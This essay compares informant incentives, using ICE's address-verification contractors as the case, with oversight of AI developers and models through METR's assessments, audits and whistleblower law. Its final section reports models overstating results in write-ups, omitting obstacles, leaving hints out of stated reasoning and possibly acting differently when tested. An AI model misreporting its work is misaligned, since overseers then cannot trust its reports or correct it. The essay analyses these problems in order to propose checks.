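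A fixed price gives a company more reason to be careless than to lie. Suppose it can take an address from a database in one hour and be right 80% of the time, or send someone to check in five hours and be right 95% of the time. Over 100 cases, skipping the visits saves 400 hours, or $12,000 at $30 an hour, and produces 15 more wrong addresses. To make the visits worthwhile, each extra error would have to cost the company at least $800 on average. If ICE noticed only one error in ten, each one it noticed would have to cost $8,000. These figures are invented, but the real accuracy bonus must also outweigh the savings from skipping visits, and it can work only if ICE finds the errors.

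Unlike a prisoner or an anonymous caller, the companies have a lot to lose, but the people who make the visits don't always. 404 Media's *Contractor Recruiting People on LinkedIn to Physically Track Immigrants for ICE* describes a pilot project offering former police and military officers $300 for each address they verified. If 90% of invented visits went unnoticed, the penalty for making one up would have to exceed $2,700 to deter it. Losing the job might be a large enough penalty for someone who expected dozens more cases, but not for someone working on his last.

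BI Incorporated, a contractor paid to find immigrants' addresses for ICE, may also gain from their arrests because its owner, GEO Group, is a private prison company that holds immigrants for ICE. According to The Intercept's *10 Companies Have Already Made $1 Million as ICE Bounty Hunters* (2025), BI could earn $121 million from location work by 2027.

#### What counts as verification

The fullest public description of the work is a request for information that ICE (2025) sent to potential bidders that October. Its terms were drafts, and the signed contracts may differ. ICE defined "verify" to include a visit that found the person, confirmed that he lived or worked at the address, confirmed that he didn't, or produced "inconclusive information". It defined "attempted" in exactly the same way. If a company's bonus depended on how many addresses it had verified in that sense, a visit that established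 nothing could count toward the bonus.

For each visit, the draft required a written description and time-stamped photographs of the place, or an explanation of why photographs weren't appropriate. A photograph of a house is good evidence that somebody went there, but almost no evidence of whether a particular man lives there, because the house looks the same either way. A photograph of his name on the letterbox would be better evidence, although the name could still be there after he had moved.

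Customs and Border Protection, another immigration agency, has asked for stronger proof from contractors it wants to deliver fine notices to people the US has already deported. Wriston, m. and Knepp (2026) report in *CBP Formally Hires Contractors to Collect Fines From People It Has Deported* that the contractor must get the person to photograph his own face. ICE could hardly ask for the same, since that would warn the person that officers might be coming. But it could pay different amounts for a sighting of the person, a record linking him to the address, and an inconclusive visit.

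ICE could also give the same name to two companies and pay more when they agree, as in peer prediction. In the draft, it recommended checking an address against several sources. But companies that buy the same commercial records would return the same out-of-date address. Some of the work may be automated. The Intercept reports that one contractor, AI Solutions 87, sells AI agents that it says can track people and map their families and associates. If two such agents searched the same records, their agreement would be no better evidence than that of informants who both went by the house number.

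#### What ICE has not published

The American Immigration Council found no public information on which databases the companies use, or how anyone checks their accuracy or corrects mistakes. The public notices also omit the bonus rates and any penalties for wrong addresses, so outsiders can't tell whether a company earns more for accuracy or speed.

ICE will discover some errors when officers go to an address and find a stranger. This is selective checking again, because officers visit only some of the addresses. If they don't find the man, the company may have been wrong, he may have moved since, or he may not have answered the door.

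A random sample would be cheap by comparison. If a company reported 50,000 confirmed addresses in a month, ICE could pick 59 at random and have someone with no stake in the company check them against independent records. If all 59 were right, ICE could be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the addresses were wrong, but that could still mean almost 2,500 households. To bring the limit down to 500 households, ICE would need 299 checks without an error, or 4,186 checks a month across all 14 companies.

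## When AI developers and AI models report on themselves

ICE could test a contractor's address by sending someone else to the door. People who oversee AI companies can rarely make that kind of independent check. The developer holds the training records, and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes in *When AI Builds AI* that companies often use new models in their own research before releasing them. The developer also writes the report on how dangerous those models are, and usually picks the outsiders who review it. Its models do a growing share of the work, and their managers learn about much of it from the models' own accounts.

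In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, based partly on a survey of its staff. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, judged Anthropic's own evidence inadequate and accepted the conclusion only because of evidence that emerged later. The survey sample was too small, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the company relied substantially on evidence it had not published.

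A developer can also misinform people without knowing it. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) says Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap, which it had previously missed, in its classifiers, the programs that screen for misuse. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, credited Anthropic with volunteering such bad news, provided it wasn't silently leaving out the worst, but outsiders can't check this by reading Anthropic's report.

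Outside reviewers can help, depending on the terms they work under. METR (2026) took no payment for its September evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, but most of its evidence came from Anthropic, which could also edit the summary. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR in October, was based only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

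That month, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team was getting "employee-like access". Anthropic said it couldn't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious people or competitors, so evaluators would see the evidence and publish their conclusions.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR published its first large assessment under this arrangement on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. METR held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks (standard tests), computing power, headcount and staff use of AI. It took no money, though Anthropic let METR use its models for free, mostly to analyse the data. Anthropic could refuse individual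 requests. METR did not ask for or receive access to try the unreleased models itself.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. They also guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up.

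The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR estimates that the company's scores have climbed 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 that covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Under other reasonable assumptions, METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and when it included other developers' models it got 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or the company tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

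Outsiders can test the released models, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that results from those models alone could reflect a single jump followed by progress at the old rate. Scores from unreleased models make a lasting acceleration more likely, and only Anthropic could supply them. METR therefore judged the evidence independently but relied on Anthropic to provide it. Anthropic is unlikely to have faked the data, because it would have had to keep many sets of records and 15 interviews consistent for eleven weeks. Showing METR an unhelpful selection of evidence would have been much easier.

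The staff's own impressions were weaker evidence. In informal polls, their average estimate was that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR rightly treated this as very loose evidence. In an experiment it ran in 2025, 16 experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them 20% faster, but the tools had made them 19% slower. The tools are far better now, but people may not have become better at judging their own speed.

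In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calls the figure of 12 plausible. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version. She estimates that a company must find better methods two to three times as fast to double overall progress without a matching increase in computing power. Researchers also need computers for their experiments, so if labour and computing matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. She raises this to about ten because good ideas become harder to find. Her calculation starts from METR's estimate that progress has doubled, so it shows that the two numbers are compatible but can't confirm that estimate.

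### What Anthropic removed, and why

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions, say where a redaction mattered, and list which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot assessment of a different risk, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. In that report, METR disclosed no important redactions beyond those noted in the text.

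Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them on the grounds that rivals could use the missing details to speed up their own research and that Anthropic had a commercial interest in keeping them secret. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that METR recorded this reasoning without endorsing it and said readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

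The company's reason is plausible. If the evidence shows which methods speed up research, publishing it could bring about the acceleration that worries METR. But Anthropic could give the same reason for removing evidence that embarrassed it, and a reader can't tell which kind was removed. Under the Admiralty Code, the public can rate METR's reliability as a source but not the credibility of its evidence. How much of the speed-up comes from AI is the question that matters most to anyone deciding whether to slow AI development, and according to Cotra, Anthropic's redactions include METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of it.

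Someone in government could read METR's full report, and Mowshowitz suggests that Congress subpoena it. Judges did something similar in Shawali Khan's case when they read search reports that his lawyers could not see. That arrangement was weak because nobody with a reason to find mistakes had read the evidence. An official who reads METR's full report would therefore need help from someone who disagrees with it.

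### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, which METR read, the company's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". According to Brinsa, METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97, and suggested that calling the result roughly two would have been more informative than calling it less than two.

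The number mattered because one threshold in Anthropic's own safety policy applies when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI was contributing much, and AI is a plausible cause. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the models Anthropic had by 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that the company had already crossed this threshold.

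A false report contains a claim that its author knows, or ought to know, is untrue, while a selective report can consist entirely of true claims, chosen or worded so that the reader draws the wrong conclusion. The August sentence was closer to a selective report. Speed-ups of 1.97 and 1.2 are both less than 2, and a reader could not tell which Anthropic had in mind. Nothing in the published documents shows that Anthropic meant to mislead anyone, and it privately doubted the estimate both as possibly too high and as possibly too low.

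Checking each sentence of a report against the facts catches false statements but not the omission of unfavourable results. Suppose a developer has ten safety tests, and a safe model passes each one 90% of the time and an unsafe model 50% of the time. If an overseer chooses three tests in advance and the model passes all three, the likelihood ratio in favour of its being safe is 0.9³ ÷ 0.5³, or about 5.8. If the developer runs all ten and publishes only three passes, the ratio is only 1.06, because an unsafe model would pass at least three of the ten 95% of the time. The published results are genuine in both cases, so the overseer also needs to know how many tests the developer ran.

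Anthropic's interests are hard to correct for because they conflict. A company preparing to sell shares may want investors to hear that its research is speeding up, but it may also prefer not to announce that it has crossed a threshold in its own safety policy. The army in the cheap-talk example could discount what the village head said because it knew he wanted more protection. But an overseer reading the August report could not be sure even which way it was biased.

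In early November, Anthropic wrote in the filing for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, five days after METR's assessment, it said that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress" rather than on what it had observed from current ones. METR's work may have prompted the change, but the filings don't establish that. US securities law makes a company liable for important omissions in such a filing as well as for false statements, so Anthropic had a strong reason to be complete. Investors don't rely on its risk reports in the same way.

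### Auditors whom developers choose

On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). The commitments are voluntary. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month after that deadline, so the companies will choose their auditors before those standards are settled.

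The best evidence on auditors hired by the companies they audit comes from pollution control. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat chose and paid the auditors who measured their emissions. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Esther Duflo and colleagues found that these auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was typically higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, had other engineers repeat some of the measurements, and later also paid the auditors for accuracy. Auditors working under these rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories then polluted less.

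The researchers made these changes together, so nobody can separate the effect of the central fund from that of the repeat measurements. The engineers could also measure a chimney again, but there is no agreed instrument for measuring whether an AI model is safe. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that AI companies don't yet make structured claims about risk that an auditor could cleanly verify or falsify. Even an honest auditor would struggle to check the claims companies do make, whoever paid the fee.

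Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold equity in a company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. METR takes no fee from Anthropic, which limits its financial dependence, but it needs access to developers' models to do its work. It lists several developers that have given it access and free use of their models. An evaluator that embarrasses a developer may not be given access again. A government could remove this pressure by assigning evaluators itself and guaranteeing their access, as the researchers did in Gujarat. An Illinois law signed in July partly addresses the problem by requiring large developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). Those developers will then be unable to avoid criticism by declining to be audited.

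### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Employees can give an overseer a second source of information, because they see the raw evidence before the company decides what to publish. On 9 October OpenAI announced it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026). OpenAI cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

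The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak communicated with METR, and said that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Each side gains if people believe its account, and OpenAI has not published its investigation, so outsiders can't tell which account is right. A company has to be able to punish employees who mishandle secrets, including those who work on safety. But other employees also have to decide what to tell an evaluator without knowing which account is right. If they think the three lost their jobs for being too open with METR, they will say less, even if OpenAI is telling the truth. Villagers in the civil wars Kalyvas studied similarly went quiet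 when they thought retaliation was likely.

### What the law offers insiders and rivals

Since January 2026, California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, has protected employees who blow the whistle if their job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the company is creating a specific and substantial danger or breaking the law. They can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or people inside the company who have authority over them or the power to investigate. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel. The law does not list outside evaluators such as METR as recipients, so it may not protect an employee who confides in one.

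New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has no whistleblower section like California's. Employees will rely on New York's general labour law, which protects people who report what they reasonably believe to be illegal or a specific and substantial danger to the public. Illinois has a similar general law for reports made in good faith.

The European Union's whistleblower directive, which now covers breaches of the AI Act, protects anyone who learned of a breach through work and had reasonable grounds to believe the information was true. The person's motives are irrelevant, but member states must penalise people who knowingly report something false. This is a sensible place to draw the line, since a disgruntled engineer can be right, and the directive still protects an honest one who turns out to be wrong. The EU's AI Office also runs an encrypted channel through which people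 can report anonymously and answer follow-up questions, such as how they know.

Developers have to report serious incidents themselves. The deadline is 15 days in California, or 24 hours if someone faces imminent death or serious injury, and New York's will be 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Under the EU's code of practice for the most capable models, the deadline is two to 15 days, depending on the harm. California's definition of an incident includes a model deceiving its developer to get around its controls outside a test, if this materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. But the reporting period starts only when the developer notices the incident and decides that it qualifies.

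Rivals can report too. California's reporting system is open to any member of the public. By law, the form must cover the date of the incident, a short description, the reasons it qualifies and whether it involved a company's internal use of a model. As on ICE's tip form, none of these items covers what the informant has to gain. In the EU, any person or company with grounds to suspect a breach of the AI Act can complain to national authorities, and a business that builds products on another company's model can complain to the AI Office. The business must give the facts, the rules it thinks the developer broke and its reasons, but the Act doesn't require it to say whether it competes with that developer. An AI company could report a real flaw in a rival's model and keep quiet about the same flaw in its own without breaking any of these complaint rules.

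The EU's AI Office can check for such omissions by demanding documents from developers and testing their models, and it can fine a company for supplying incomplete as well as false information. In California, a developer that redacts its published safety documents must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as secrecy allows, and keep the full version for five years. Both rules preserve the raw evidence for a later investigator, which prisoners at Guantánamo could not count on.

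### What models leave out of their accounts

AI models now write many of the reports that developers rely on. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Epoch could tell because it had measured the gains, but a manager who had only the write-ups would have thought the work had gone much better than it did.

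Models also give selective accounts. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its new models took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, the company's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. The finding is easier to believe than a flattering one would be, because OpenAI was reporting a weakness in products it was trying to sell.

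Asking a model to explain itself produces another self-report. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to test questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Both models are old, and their successors may do better. The experiment doesn't show that the models were hiding anything, since a person can also be influenced by a hint without realising it.

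Suppose a company asks an agent to repair its billing software, and the agent reports that all the tests pass. An overseer can compare this with the log, a record of every command and its result. The log might show that the agent ran only 38 of the 40 tests because the other two needed a missing file. The program that executes the commands has to write this log, because a log written by the agent would come from the same source as its account. To catch omissions, the overseer should list everything that failed in the log and check whether the agent's account mentions each failure.

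A log can't show whether 40 passing tests mean that the software works. To check that, somebody has to rerun the job on new invoices, starting from the original files. This takes longer, but a company can do it for a random sample of tasks chosen after the agent has finished. Rerunning works for invoices and for Epoch's experiments because the right answer is measurable. It works much less well for a literature review or a safety argument, where somebody has to judge quality.

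For that kind of work, the company can use a separate evaluator, ideally one that sees the files and the log before it reads the agent's own account. Copies of the same model are inexpensive and readily available, but they can share blind spots and miss the same error, so their agreement adds little, as with informants who repeat a single source. Models from different companies are a better choice, though they can still make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models and found that, on one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same answer 60% of the time. Chance would produce 33%, since each question had three wrong options.

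The same problem arises when a model helps judge its maker's safety. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) includes Claude's review of the company's assessment of whether its models are misaligned, meaning that they pursue aims their developer didn't intend. Claude may well find gaps in the argument, and readers can check any it points to. Its approval is much weaker evidence, because a misaligned model might approve the assessment, and so might a well-behaved one with the same blind spots as the models under review.

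The penalties that deter human informants don't transfer simply to AI models, which have no fee, career or freedom to lose. A developer can train a model to avoid the kinds of false accounts that checks expose, but if the checks miss some, the training rewards those, much as an army does when it pays informants for undetected lies. A regulator would do better to penalize the developer, which has money and a reputation to lose.

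Random checks also work well on models, and in one respect they work better than on people. An overseer can give a model the same task a hundred times, with the file missing in half of them, and count how often the model mentions it, which an army could not do with a human informant. The count will mislead if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test, and Anthropic lists as a limitation of its own assessment that this may be more common than it believes. Checks on ordinary work, selected at random after the work is done, are less prone to this problem. An overseer also has to repeat the checks for each new version, because a good record does not transfer from one model to the next. GPT-6.2 Astra behaved better than GPT-6 Astra in the simulated workplace but was worse, in those two tests, at admitting what had stopped it.
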